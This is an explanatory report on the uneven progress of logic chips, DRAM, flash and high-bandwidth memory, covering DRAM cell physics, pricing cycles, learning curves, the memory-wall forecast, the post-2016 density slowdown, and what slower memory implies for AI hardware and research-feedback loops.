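# Unequal progress in logic, DRAM, flash and high-bandwidth memory, and what it means for AI hardware

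## The four kinds of chip and how their progress is measured

Computers use two broad families of chip. Logic chips carry out calculations, and memory chips hold the data that the calculations need. Manufacturers make both by printing tiny circuits on silicon wafers, then cutting the wafers into small rectangles called dies. For decades both families improved mainly because engineers kept shrinking the circuits, though never at the same pace. The density of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, once doubled every 18 months, faster than that of logic. It now takes about ten years to double, according to Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, while logic has slowed much less. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because the chips that run language models need a lot of fast memory, and because some forecasts of AI progress depend on hardware continuing to improve.

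### What each chip does in an AI server

The logic chips at the centre of an AI server are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which do a very large number of multiplications in parallel. A language model consists of billions of numbers (its weights), and the accelerator must fetch each weight from memory before multiplying by it. No single kind of memory is fast, high-capacity and cheap, so designers combine several.

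SRAM is the fastest kind of memory. It is made of transistors on the logic die, so this report counts it as part of the logic chip. It is also bulky, and Patel and colleagues put its cost per byte at at least 100 times that of DRAM, so a logic chip carries only megabytes of it.

DRAM stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. Servers usually use DRAM in modules, which are small circuit boards that carry several dies each. The current standard for these modules is DDR5. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of storage cell in a different package. The manufacturer stacks eight or more DRAM dies and runs thousands of vertical wires through them, and the stack sits right beside the logic die. NAND flash keeps its data without power. It stores far more data per dollar than DRAM, but it is slow and wears out as data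 is written to it.

*DRAM and Advanced Packaging Define the Future of Energy-Efficient AI*, a page from the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, describes how data is usually divided among the three kinds of memory. HBM holds what the accelerator needs immediately, ordinary DRAM holds what doesn't fit in HBM, and flash stores "cold" data that isn't currently in use.

The table below gives orders of magnitude, with prices from before the shortage that began in late 2025. The capacities, delays and bandwidths for HBM, DRAM and flash come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The SRAM bandwidth comes from *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (Woo, Elsasser and Song, 2025). The prices are less certain. The flash price and the SRAM delay come from *Memory hierarchy*, an anonymous reference page. The HBM price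 is inferred from two estimates. Patel and colleagues put HBM at three or more times the price of DDR5 per gigabyte, and the price tracker DRAMeXchange put the HBM3E generation at four to five times.

| Memory | Capacity | Delay before data arrives | Bandwidth | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on a logic die | megabytes | about 1–15 nanoseconds | tens of terabytes a second | $300 or more |
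| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 10–100 nanoseconds | 1,638 GB a second | roughly $9–15 |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 10–100 nanoseconds | 51 GB a second | $3–4 |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | tens of microseconds | 4 GB a second | about $0.07 |

Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time each device needs to deliver its whole contents once. The HBM stack takes about 0.03 seconds, the DDR5 module 1.25 seconds and the flash card 17 minutes. These times limit how fast a language model can write its answer, because it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a phase called decode, and has to read its weights again for every token. A single user would get less than one token a second if the weights filled the DDR5 module, and about 34 if they filled the HBM stack.

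### Six measures that can disagree

"Memory has improved" can mean at least six things. Bit density is the number of bits per square millimetre of chip. Capacity per die is density multiplied by the die's area, so a manufacturer can raise it just by making a bigger die. Cost per bit is what the manufacturer spends, and selling price per bit is what the customer pays. Bandwidth is the amount of data that moves in or out per second. Latency is the delay between asking for data and receiving it.

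A designer can increase bandwidth by adding wires, since more wires carry more bits at once, but they don't speed up the reading of a single cell. The HBM stack in the table therefore has 32 times the bandwidth of the DDR5 module but a latency in the same range. Latency also depends on how busy the memory is, and Woo and colleagues list "latency under load" as a separate characteristic.

Memory can improve on one measure while getting worse on another, as a comparison of an ordinary 16-gigabit DRAM die with a 16-gigabit HBM die shows. Patel and colleagues report that the HBM die is about twice as large because its vertical wiring takes up so much room. Its bit density is therefore about half that of the ordinary die. Its cost per bit is higher because each wafer yields about half as many bits, and stacking adds further cost. Its bandwidth is much higher because it has 256 data connections,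 compared with 16 on a low-power DRAM chip of the kind found in phones. Latency is almost the same.

Published figures for DRAM have the same problem. Patel and colleagues say that density has only doubled in the last decade. Ma and Patterson say that a fourfold rise in capacity from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten years. Both can be right, even though the second increase is twice the first, because density is measured in bits per unit of area and capacity in bits per die.

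### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources give a doubling time, some a yearly rate, and some a total over several years. To compare them, take the total factor of improvement F over n years. The yearly growth rate g is then

g = F^(1/n) − 1

A doubling in ten years means F = 2 and n = 10, which gives 7% a year. Patel and colleagues put recent progress in logic density at 30–40% every two years. The midpoint, 35%, means F = 1.35 and n = 2, which gives 16% a year. (Halving 35% gives 17.5%, which is slightly too high because growth compounds.) Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years: about ten at 7% and a bit over four at 16%. This shortcut works well for modest rates but badly for fast ones, such as DRAM's old pace of 59% a year, which is a doubling every 18 months.

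Over ten years, growth of 59% a year multiplies density by about 100, 16% by about 4.5 and 7% by about 2.

### Why prices track technology only over long spans

Selling price is the easiest of the six measures to find, but over short periods it is the worst guide to technical progress. Memory chips from different makers are nearly interchangeable, so in a weak market suppliers compete mainly on price. New factories take years to build, so when demand jumps, output cannot keep up and prices rise sharply. When the new factories open, or demand drops, there is a glut. Patel and colleagues describe fifty years of such cycles and argue that slow density growth has made the swings worse. When each wafer held many more bits every year or two, falling costs eased shortages, whereas now the industry can add supply only by building factories.

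The shortage of 2026 is an extreme case. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, citing the research firm Counterpoint, put the average DRAM price in the third quarter at $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte (a byte is eight bits), up from an earlier level of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. Bit shipments rose only about 4% in the quarter. The price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, though its capacity did not change.

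The same happened with flash. Counterpoint's analyst Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reported that revenue rose around 400% in a year on 14% more bits, so the price per bit more than quadrupled. According to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026), the research firm TrendForce expects a surplus of flash in 2027, with contract prices falling from the second quarter. TrendForce expects DRAM to stay scarce, with its price rising more slowly.

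Even the price of one kind of memory relative to another can mislead. At the end of 2025 DRAMeXchange expected HBM3E's premium over server DDR5 to shrink from four or five times to between one and two times within a year, because ordinary DRAM had become scarce and not because HBM had become easier to make. A smaller premium also doesn't mean that HBM is cheap. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027 as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte.

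A price spike can distort even a long-run trend. If a price series starts in a normal year and ends at the top of a fivefold spike, the spike distorts the trend over ten years by 17% a year, far more than the 7% a year at which DRAM density has been growing. Over thirty years the distortion is still about 5% a year. It is safer to compare years at similar points in the cycle, or to use density and bandwidth, which shortages don't affect.

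### Research returns and hardware feedback

The yearly rate of progress leaves out how much work went into it. Economists who study this use the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Suppose chip engineers had put in a total of one million working years by 2010 and two million by 2020, so that the input doubled once. If the number of calculations a dollar buys also doubled over that decade, r is 1. If it quadrupled, r is 2, which is how *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains the scale. If it rose by only 41%, which is half a doubling, r is 0.5.

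A research workforce of constant size that takes ten years to double its cumulative effort needs twenty years for the next doubling and forty for the one after that. Steady exponential progress therefore requires a research effort that keeps growing. The doubling time of the output equals the doubling time of the cumulative input divided by r, so if the input doubles every ten years, the output doubles every two years when r is 5 and every ten years when r is 1. Slow progress in memory does not by itself prove low returns, since research on memory might have grown more slowly than research on logic. The value of r also depends on which output is measured, and the same engineers' work could have a low r for DRAM density and a high one for HBM bandwidth.

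Returns matter most where AI does the research. In hardware feedback, AI helps design better chips, which allow more and stronger AI, which then does more chip research. An early form of this loop already exists. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that Google has used AlphaChip, an AI method for laying out the parts of a chip, in each new generation of its TPU since 2020. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate a loop that makes chips better from one that makes more of them. The first has a lag of many months, because factories must adopt the new technology and then produce a stock of new chips. The second has a lag of years, because it requires building the factories. They argue that once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down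 if it is below. They estimate that r is about 5 for calculations per dollar, though they expect it to be lower when only the thinking part of research grows and as chips get closer to physical limits.

### Three senses in which memory could bind

That estimate concerns calculations, but an AI chip also needs memory. Economists use the example of a factory that can make unlimited left shoes but can sell only as many pairs as it has right shoes. Right shoes are the binding constraint, meaning the input whose improvement would raise the total most, because the other inputs can't be fully used without it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe the objection that one input can limit the rest, but set it aside in their model. People who call memory the bottleneck of AI may be making any of three separate claims.

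One is about the speed of a given chip. If data arrives more slowly than the logic can use it, the logic sits idle, and a faster processor with the same memory would gain little. Engineers call the widening gap between the two speeds the memory wall. A review of the field, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), takes this view, naming memory rather than arithmetic as the defining constraint. Ma and Patterson say more specifically that memory usually limits decode, whereas computation often limits the earlier phase, in which the model reads the user's input.

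Another claim is that a shortage of HBM can limit how many accelerators the industry finishes, however fast each one runs, because an accelerator is not a usable product without its HBM. The evidence for this claim concerns factories, who gets their wafers, and what else those wafers could have been used to make.

The last sense concerns the long-run rate of hardware progress. Memory binds in this sense if its slow improvement limits how fast whole systems improve over decades, and therefore how strong hardware feedback is.

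One of these claims can be true when another is false. A chip may spend most of its time waiting for data even in a year when memory makers have unsold stock, and a shortage may halve the output of accelerators for two years without changing the long-run trend. More bandwidth per chip addresses the first problem, more factories address the second, and more productive research addresses the third.

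The third claim is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how far designers can substitute one component for another. At recent rates, logic density grows about 4.5-fold in a decade and DRAM density twofold. If designers could not substitute at all, a system that needed both in fixed proportion would improve only twofold, and the rest of the gain in logic would be wasted. In practice, they can buy more memory dies for each processor, stack the dies higher, or rewrite the software so that it moves less data. The faster the cost of these measures rises, the more memory will limit systems in the long run.

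## 1970 to 2004: memory density led while memory speed fell behind

Until about 1970, most computers used magnetic cores, tiny rings on a grid of wires, as their main memory. Intel's 1103, a 1,024-bit DRAM chip, went on sale in 1970 at one cent per bit and quickly replaced magnetic cores, according to the Computer History Museum's *1970*. By 2000, a DRAM chip held about 260,000 times as many bits, but the delay in fetching a bit had shrunk far less. Both trends follow from how the memory cell works and what customers were willing to pay for.

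### How a DRAM cell works

Each DRAM cell has a capacitor and a transistor that acts as a switch. The cells sit in a grid, with a word line along each row and a bit line along each column. The word line turns on all the switches in its row, and the bit line carries charge to and from the cells in its column. To write a bit, the chip turns on the word line and sets the bit line to a high or low voltage, which fills or empties the capacitor. Turning the word line off traps the charge, but the charge leaks away within milliseconds.

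Reading is harder, because the capacitor is tiny and the bit line is long. Shirriff (2020), in *Reverse-engineering the classic MK4116 16-kilobit DRAM chip*, gives figures for a chip that the company Mostek introduced in 1976 and that went into the Apple II and the IBM PC. The cell has a capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) of 40 femtofarads, and the bit line has 800. When the switch turns on, the charge spreads over both, and the voltage of the bit line changes by

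ΔV = (V_cell − V_line) × C_cell / (C_cell + C_line)

The chip charges the bit line to 12 volts beforehand. If the cell also holds 12 volts, the line stays at 12 volts. If the cell holds zero, the line drops by 12 × 40/840, or about 0.57 volts. *The evolution of DRAM cell technology*, a late-1990s overview by IBM engineers El-Kareh, Bronner and Schuster, compares this to connecting a small container of water to a large tank and watching whether the level in the tank moves.

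A circuit called the sense amplifier detects the change by comparing two bit lines. One is connected to the cell, and the other to a dummy cell whose half-size capacitor lowers that line by about 0.29 volts, midway between the two possible results. The amplifier is just two transistors, each wired to pull the other's line down. Whichever line starts slightly lower falls to zero. On these ideal figures, the amplifier has to detect a difference of a little under 0.3 volts, but Shirriff puts the real signal at only about 0.1 volts.

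Reading a cell empties or fills its capacitor, which destroys the stored bit. But the switch is still on when the amplifier finishes, so the full-strength voltage flows back into the cell and restores the bit. Refreshing is the same operation without sending the result anywhere. The MK4116 refreshes one row of 128 cells at a time and must refresh all 128 rows every two milliseconds.

Shirriff adds that if the cells had given a stronger signal, the designers would have made them smaller to save money.

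### Why the one-transistor cell had to wait

Robert Dennard of IBM applied for a patent on this cell in 1967, but Intel's 1103 used three transistors per bit. Patel and colleagues explain that the 1103 stored charge on the gate of a transistor, which amplified the signal inside the cell and left the charge undisturbed. Dennard's cell was smaller and simpler, but nobody had a practical way to read it.

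Karl Stein of Siemens presented a suitable sense amplifier in 1971, but Siemens had no use for it and moved him to other work. Robert Proebsting of Mostek later used the same principle. Patel and colleagues say he rediscovered it independently, while the Computer History Museum credits Stein's published methods. Mostek combined the principle with Dennard's cell in the MK4116. Intel was already selling a 16-kilobit chip, but Mostek's beat it in the market.

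The sense amplifier mattered so much because many cells could share one. The MK4116 has 128 sense amplifiers for 16,384 cells, or one for every 128, whereas each cell in the 1103 needed its own. Mostek also saved money on the package by having the chip receive the row and column numbers one after the other on the same pins. The package therefore needed only 16 pins, while Intel's 4-kilobit chip needed 22.

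### Four times the bits every three years

El-Kareh and colleagues report that the number of bits per chip then quadrupled about every three years. Patterson's *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (2004) compares DRAM from 1980 and 2000. The density row and most of the yearly rates below follow from his figures.

| DRAM | 1980 | 2000 | Improvement | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
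| Capacity per die | 64 kilobits | 256 megabits | 4,000 times | 52% |
| Die area | 35 mm² | 204 mm² | (6 times larger) | 9% |
| Bit density | 1.9 kilobits per mm² | 1.3 megabits per mm² | 700 times | 39% |
| Bandwidth of a module | 13 MB a second | 1,600 MB a second | 120 times | 27% |
| Latency | 225 nanoseconds | 52 nanoseconds | 4 times | 7% |

Density grew more slowly than the 18-month doubling that Patel and colleagues report. That rate roughly fits capacity per die, which also rose because dies were growing. El-Kareh and colleagues put die growth at 40–50% per generation, which leaves density rising by about 40% a year, in line with the table. At that rate, density doubled about every two years and rose nearly 30-fold in a decade, not the 100-fold that an 18-month doubling implies. The later slowdown to a doubling in ten years was therefore somewhat less steep than the usual comparison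 suggests, though still severe.

Prices fell at a similar pace. The 1103 cost one cent per bit in 1970, and El-Kareh and colleagues put the cost in the late 1990s at a ten-thousandth of a cent. The cost per bit therefore fell about 29% a year, so a dollar bought about 40% more bits each year. This matches the growth in density, as one would expect if a square millimetre of finished memory chip cost roughly the same from one generation to the next.

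Each generation put four times as many cells on a chip. Finer printing cut line widths by 30%, which halved the area of a given circuit, so four times as many cells would still have needed a die twice as large. Engineers kept die growth to 40–50% by redesigning the cell. From the 4-megabit generation of the mid-1980s, that meant building the capacitor into the silicon as a trench or above it as a stack. The capacitor still needed a capacitance of 30–40 femtofarads however small the cell was, which later became a serious obstacle to shrinking.

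Makers could also repair faulty chips and sell them. They built spare rows and columns into each chip, tested it, and used a laser to replace defective ones with the spares. El-Kareh and colleagues say this sometimes raised the share of usable chips from under 1% to over 50%.

The business attracted many firms. The process was fairly simple and every generation needed new factories, so a newcomer with enough money could start with the latest equipment. Japanese makers passed American ones in 1981 and held around 80% of the market by 1987, and Korean makers overtook the Japanese in 1998. Patel and colleagues count more than 20 manufacturers in the mid-1990s.

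### Where new processes were first proved

New Electronics' *DRAM refresher* describes DRAM as the main driver of semiconductor manufacturing for 25 years, in everything except die size, where processors led. DRAM makers competed on cost per bit, so they had more reason than anyone to adopt finer printing early. They sold huge volumes of one design, so a new machine paid for itself quickly. DRAM cells also leaked charge if the silicon contained impurities or damage, which made them a strict test of material quality. El-Kareh and colleagues give the example of chemical-mechanical polishing, which grinds each layer flat before the next is added. Chipmakers introduced it for 4-megabit DRAM and kept it for every later generation. Repair probably helped too, since a maker can start selling repairable chips while its process still causes defects.

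People in the industry also made the stronger claim that experience producing DRAM lowered a firm's costs for later chips. For this reason, American officials worried in the 1980s that Japan's lead in one generation would become permanent. The evidence that experience with one chip lowered the cost of later ones is weak.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, using average prices and the quarterly shipments of 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. When a chip is new, as much as 90% of output can be defective, but the share can fall below 10% with experience. Irwin and Klenow wanted to know how fast this improvement lowered costs, and whose experience contributed to it.

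Firms do not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from a standard model of competition, in which each firm chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given. The cost of making one more chip is then

marginal cost = price × (1 + s/η)

where s is the firm's market share and η is the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1%. They set η at −1.8, so a firm with 18% of the market had a marginal cost 10% below the price. (The cost is net of the future savings that the extra experience brings.) They then estimated how cost fell with cumulative output, letting the data decide how much weight rivals' output should get.

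Costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of cumulative output, so after ten doublings a chip would cost about a tenth as much as at the start. A firm learned about a third as much from a chip made by a rival as from one of its own, whether or not the rival was in the same country. Since the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, firms usually learned more from others' production than from their own. Japanese firms learned no faster than the rest. In more recent work on chipmaking, Goldberg and Juhász also find large spillovers across borders, which they attribute partly to customers and suppliers deliberately sharing knowledge.

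The average learning rate of 20% is more reliable than the figures for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with output, the rate for 1-megabit chips dropped to about 1% and the rate for 4-megabit chips rose to 32%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds lower rates for DRAM after accounting for firms making several products at once, and finds that learning is faster early in a chip's life. It is also unclear how much of the 20% came from learning by doing, since *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on reducing defects rather than to volume itself. Some of the 20% therefore reflects research, but it can't be used to estimate returns to research, because it is based on the number of chips made, not the amount of research done.

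On the stronger claim, Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation noticeably reduced the next generation's costs in only two of seven cases. Seven new firms entered the market with the 64-kilobit generation while five left, which would be odd if past production gave a big advantage. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found much more carry-over for EPROMs, an older type of memory that keeps its data without power, so the result may not hold for all memory. These findings are consistent with the polishing example, because a firm could buy a machine that others had proved on DRAM without ever having made DRAM.

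### Why latency improved so little

In Patterson's comparison, DRAM latency improved only fourfold in twenty years. Between 1982 and 2001, the peak number of instructions Intel's processors completed per second rose 2,250-fold, and their latency improved 20-fold. Latency improved more slowly than bandwidth in all four technologies he examined, which were processors, DRAM, disks and computer networks. In the time that bandwidth took to double, latency improved by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. DRAM improved the least in both bandwidth and latency.

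Part of the explanation is physical. Smaller circuits leave room for more connections, which raise bandwidth, but a request for a single bit still has to travel along a word line and a bit line. Patterson says these long lines account for most of the access time. Some methods of raising bandwidth add delay, such as queuing requests to keep the connection busy. DRAM makers also tuned their transistors for low leakage, which made them slower. They could shorten the lines by dividing the grid into smaller blocks, but more blocks need more sense amplifiers, which take up room that could hold cells.

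*The Memory Gap and the Future of High Performance Memories* (Wilkes, 2001) adds an economic explanation. In the mid-1980s American chip companies, under pressure from Japanese competition, mostly abandoned DRAM for processors, and the two industries separated. Processor makers depended on new designs, even ones that had a small market at first. DRAM makers sold a commodity on thin margins. All their customers wanted more memory, so one design could serve everyone, and a faster but more expensive chip for a few workstation makers wouldn't pay for its development. DRAM makers did raise bandwidth, because that took only cheap changes to their existing chips. (Patterson notes that bandwidth is also easier to advertise.) Wilkes wanted lower latency, and thought it would take more pins, especially address pins, which Mostek had economised on.

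### The forecast of a memory wall

Computer designers dealt with slow DRAM by adding caches, which are small blocks of SRAM that keep copies of recently used data close to the processor. SRAM takes 8 to 16 times the area of DRAM for the same number of bits, according to El-Kareh and colleagues, but programs tend to reuse the same data, so even a small cache can handle most requests. Caches probably weakened demand for faster DRAM further, since buyers could get most of the speed of SRAM at close to the price of DRAM.

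Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, a short note that appeared in a journal the following year, argued that caches would not be enough. The average time to reach memory is

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

where p is the share of requests that the cache can answer, t_c is the cache's delay and t_m is the delay of DRAM. They measured time in processor cycles and assumed that the cache kept up with the processor, so t_c is always 1. With p at 99% and DRAM taking 4 cycles, the average is 0.99 + 0.04 = 1.03, and the slowness of DRAM hardly matters.

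They then assumed that processors would speed up by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%. DRAM's own delay shrinks slightly each year, but the processor's cycle shrinks much faster, so the delay in cycles grows by 68% a year. Starting from 4 cycles in 1995, the formula gives:

| Year | DRAM delay (cycles) | Average delay (cycles) | Share of the average due to DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.0 | 4% |
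| 2000 | 54 | 1.5 | 35% |
| 2005 | 730 | 8.3 | 88% |
| 2010 | 9,800 | 99 | 99% |

They put the wall at an average memory access time of five cycles. At least one instruction in five uses memory, so beyond that point the processor finishes its other work and waits for memory, and making it faster gains nothing. The wall would arrive around 2004 at a cache hit rate of 99%, within five years at 90%, and within twelve at 99.8%. They argued that a larger cache wouldn't help because they had already assumed a perfect one, which missed only when the program used data for the first time.

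The forecast's assumption about DRAM was accurate, since Patterson also gives 7% a year, but its assumption about processors was too high. Patterson gives 50% a year, which would move the wall to about 2009, and Wilkes gives 60%. The starting point of 4 cycles looks low. Wilkes reports that a miss took 8 to 32 cycles on the smaller computers of 1990 and about 128 on a fast workstation in 2000. The gap in 2000 was therefore more than twice as large as the forecast implied, but it had grown 4-fold to 16-fold in ten years, far less than the forecast's 180-fold.

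### How far caches postponed it

The most damaging assumption was that the hit rate would stay fixed. Ertl points out in *The Memory Wall Fallacy* that first-time misses depend on how much data a program touches, not on how many instructions it runs. A program that uses one gigabyte can load it in under a second at the bandwidth of Patterson's DRAM module of 2000, and its rate of first-time misses then falls towards zero as it keeps running. Caches were also fetching larger blocks, from 16 bytes at a time on Intel's 486 to 128 on the Pentium 4, so each miss brought in more neighbouring data. Ertl concludes that programs that reuse their data well would never hit the wall.

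This seems right, and it refutes the claim that every program must end up waiting for memory. Wulf and McKee were less sure of that than their title suggests. They wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts that computers would stop getting faster. But Ertl accepts that the gap was widening and that memory does come to limit some programs. In 2016, HPCwire's *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends* still reported that processors were outpacing memory.

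Caches also took up a large share of the transistors that progress in logic had added. Patterson's example is Intel's Itanium 2 processor, which had 211 million transistors, about 85% of them in caches. He feared that designers had already used the main ways of hiding latency, including fetching data before the program needs it. *Missing the Memory Wall* proposed building a simpler processor into the memory chip instead of adding more cache. Wilkes doubted that such a chip could hold enough memory for demanding work.

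Caches help least with programs that repeatedly work through more data than the cache can hold. Wilkes gave three-dimensional simulations and large databases as examples. Language models later became an extreme case because they reread their weights for every token. A cache can even slow such programs down, which is why the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s had no data cache.

Wilkes also suspected that DRAM would stop shrinking before processors did. DRAM was already behind at least one forecast. El-Kareh and colleagues had expected one-gigabit chips by the end of the century, but the first commercial ones appeared in 2003, according to New Electronics.

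## From the late 1990s: why DRAM density slowed

Wilkes was right to suspect that DRAM would stop shrinking before processors did, though the date depends on the measure. Patel and colleagues say that logic was well ahead of DRAM by about 2000. The number of bits per die fell below its earlier trend a few years later, but bit density seems to have kept growing fast until about 2016. Since then, each new generation has increased density by only about a fifth, mainly because smaller capacitors give a weaker signal and are very hard to make.

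### Dating the slowdown

The capacity of a DRAM die grew by 52% a year from 1980 to 2003, when the first one-gigabit chips appeared. It then grew by 21% a year until the 8-gigabit die of 2014. According to Ma and Patterson, the dies in HBM4, released in 2026, hold up to 32 gigabits, so growth since 2014 has been about 12% a year. In *Prospects for Memory* (2019), Pawlowski, a former chief technologist of the DRAM maker Micron, dates the slowdown to 2007, when capacity dropped below its long-run curve after 30 years above it.

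Judging by capacity per die makes the slowdown in density look earlier than it was, because makers also stopped enlarging their dies. The 256-megabit die that Patterson lists for 2000 covered 204 mm². In 2024 the most common die held 16 gigabits, 64 times as much. At the density that Patel and colleagues give for a recent Micron generation, 0.435 gigabits per mm², that die would cover less than 40 mm². Density therefore rose more than 300-fold between 2000 and about 2023, or 29% a year on average.

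That average is hard to reconcile with density only doubling from 2013 to 2023. Together, the two figures would mean that density grew by 48% a year from 2000 to 2013, faster than the 39% a year of the 1980s and 1990s.

The size of each generation's step suggests a slightly higher recent rate. Makers label their current generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ (the last three are also written 1a, 1b and 1c), all with a smallest feature between 10 and 20 nanometres. Choe's *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* compares the cell dimensions of the three largest makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. For many years Micron shrank its dimensions to 75–85% of their previous length with each generation. By 1z the figure was above 92% for Samsung and SK hynix and about 92% for Micron, and Choe expected it to stay above 90% for the next three generations. Density is inversely proportional to the square of length,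 so a shrink to 80% raises density by 56%, but a shrink to 92% raises it by only 18%. HardverFokusz.hu's *Új technológiai ütemtervet mutatott be a Micron* (2026) reports that Micron promises a gain of a little over 20% for its next generation, 1δ.

The six generations from 1x to 1γ took about ten years, starting around 2016. Five steps between generations, each raising density by 18–20%, multiply it by 2.3 to 2.5 in total, or 9–10% a year. Growth of 39% a year until 2016 and 9% afterwards would also give roughly the density of 2023. A doubling every eight years is therefore probably a better estimate than a doubling every ten.

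### A weaker signal

A full cell in the MK4116 of 1976 held about 3 million electrons. A modern cell holds about 40,000, and the chip still has to detect them at the end of a long bit line.

Modern chips charge the bit line to half the supply voltage before each read, so a full cell raises it and an empty cell lowers it by the same amount. With V as the supply voltage and Cs and Cb as the capacitances of the cell and the bit line, the formula for the MK4116's signal becomes

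ΔV = (V/2) × Cs / (Cs + Cb)

Patel and colleagues put the cell's capacitance at 6–7 femtofarads and the bit line's at more than 30. At 6.5 and 30 femtofarads, with DDR5's 1.1-volt supply, the signal is 0.55 × 6.5/36.5, or about 0.098 volts. The MK4116's signal was 0.29 volts, so the signal has fallen threefold while the supply voltage has fallen elevenfold. Shorter and thinner bit lines offset much of the effect of the lower voltage, because their capacitance dropped from 20 times the cell's to less than five times.

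If a maker halves the cell's capacitance to 3.25 femtofarads and changes nothing else, the signal drops to 0.55 × 3.25/33.25, or about 0.054 volts.

That might still be enough if sense amplifiers were perfect, but an amplifier's two transistors are never quite identical. They differ slightly in their dimensions and in the number of impurity atoms, which affects the voltage at which each one turns on. Woo and colleagues put the resulting error at a few tens of millivolts and say it gets much worse as the transistors shrink. If the error is 30 millivolts, halving the cell's capacitance cuts the remaining margin from 68 millivolts to 24. When the error is larger than the signal, the amplifier reads the wrong bit and then writes it back into the cell.

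Designers can make the amplifier's transistors larger, but the transistors have to fit within the spacing of the bit lines, which shrinks along with the cells. Designers can also add a step before each read in which the amplifier measures and cancels its own error. This step takes time and has to be tuned carefully, because it leaves some of the error in place if it is too short and overcorrects if it is too long. Shorter bit lines would strengthen the signal but require more amplifiers, and amplifiers, drivers and other circuits already take up about half of a DRAM chip.

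### Taller capacitors and leakier cells

In the 1990s engineers thought a DRAM cell needed 30–40 femtofarads of capacitance. Choe reports that capacitance fell below 10 femtofarads in the 1z and 1α generations and might reach 5 or 6 by 1γ, though makers would prefer to stay above 6 or 7.

The capacitance is proportional to the area of the capacitor's plates and inversely proportional to the thickness of the insulator between them. It also depends on the insulating material. When the cell gets narrower, a maker can keep the same plate area by making the capacitor taller. Today's capacitors are around 1,000 nanometres tall and tens of nanometres across, and the ratio of height to width is approaching 100 to 1.

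To build a DRAM capacitor, the maker etches a deep, narrow hole and coats its walls with several layers, each a few nanometres thick. The holes must be straight, or neighbouring capacitors will touch, and each must line up exactly with its transistor. A deeper hole also needs a thicker protective mask on the surface, and thick masks are harder to pattern finely.

Makers have already thinned the insulator to 6 or 7 nanometres, and current leaks more easily through a thinner one. Choe thinks the present materials, based on zirconium and aluminium oxides, are unlikely to work in DRAM processes below 10 nanometres. Strontium titanate with ruthenium plates is a promising replacement because it stores more charge for the same size, but makers would still need tools that can coat such narrow holes evenly with it.

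Charge also leaks through the transistor and into the surrounding silicon, so each cell must still give a readable signal just before its next refresh. Woo and colleagues give the longest safe time between refreshes as

t = (Cs / I) × [V_s − (1 + Cb/Cs) × V_min]

Here I is the leakage current, V_s is the difference between a fresh cell's voltage and the bit line's starting voltage, and V_min is the smallest signal the amplifier can reliably detect. With the numbers above (0.55 volts for V_s and 0.03 volts for V_min), halving the cell's capacitance cuts the safe time by 68%, even if the leakage current stays the same. A chip that refreshes every 32 milliseconds would have to refresh about every 10 milliseconds. Refreshing already accounts for 10% or more of DRAM's power use.

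Packing rows closer together worsens rowhammer, an effect in which a program that repeatedly opens one row can disturb the charge in the next row and flip bits there. As cells shrink, word lines also become thinner, which raises their electrical resistance, so the far end of a row switches on later. Woo and colleagues say this delay is approaching the limit that DRAM's read and write timings allow.

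### Cell layouts and finer printing

Chip engineers use F for the width of the finest line they can print. Neighbouring lines need a gap of the same width between them, so one line and its gap take up 2F. A memory cell sits where a word line crosses a bit line, so the smallest possible cell in a flat grid measures 2F by 2F, or 4F².

Real cells started out much larger. Pawlowski lists cell sizes of about 22F², 16F², 12F², 8F² and 6F² in turn, which means that better layouts alone raised the density of the cell grid almost fourfold. The first 6F² chips appeared in 2007. 이 (2026), in *'4F²' 두고 갈라진 한·미·중 D램 삼국지… 정공법이냐 우회로냐*, a Korean trade-press comparison of the makers' plans, says the industry has stayed with 6F² since the early 2010s. Density has thus depended on shrinking F for over a decade, just as F became harder to shrink. (Pawlowski adds that the cells are strictly closer to 7F², because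 F is no longer the same in both directions.)

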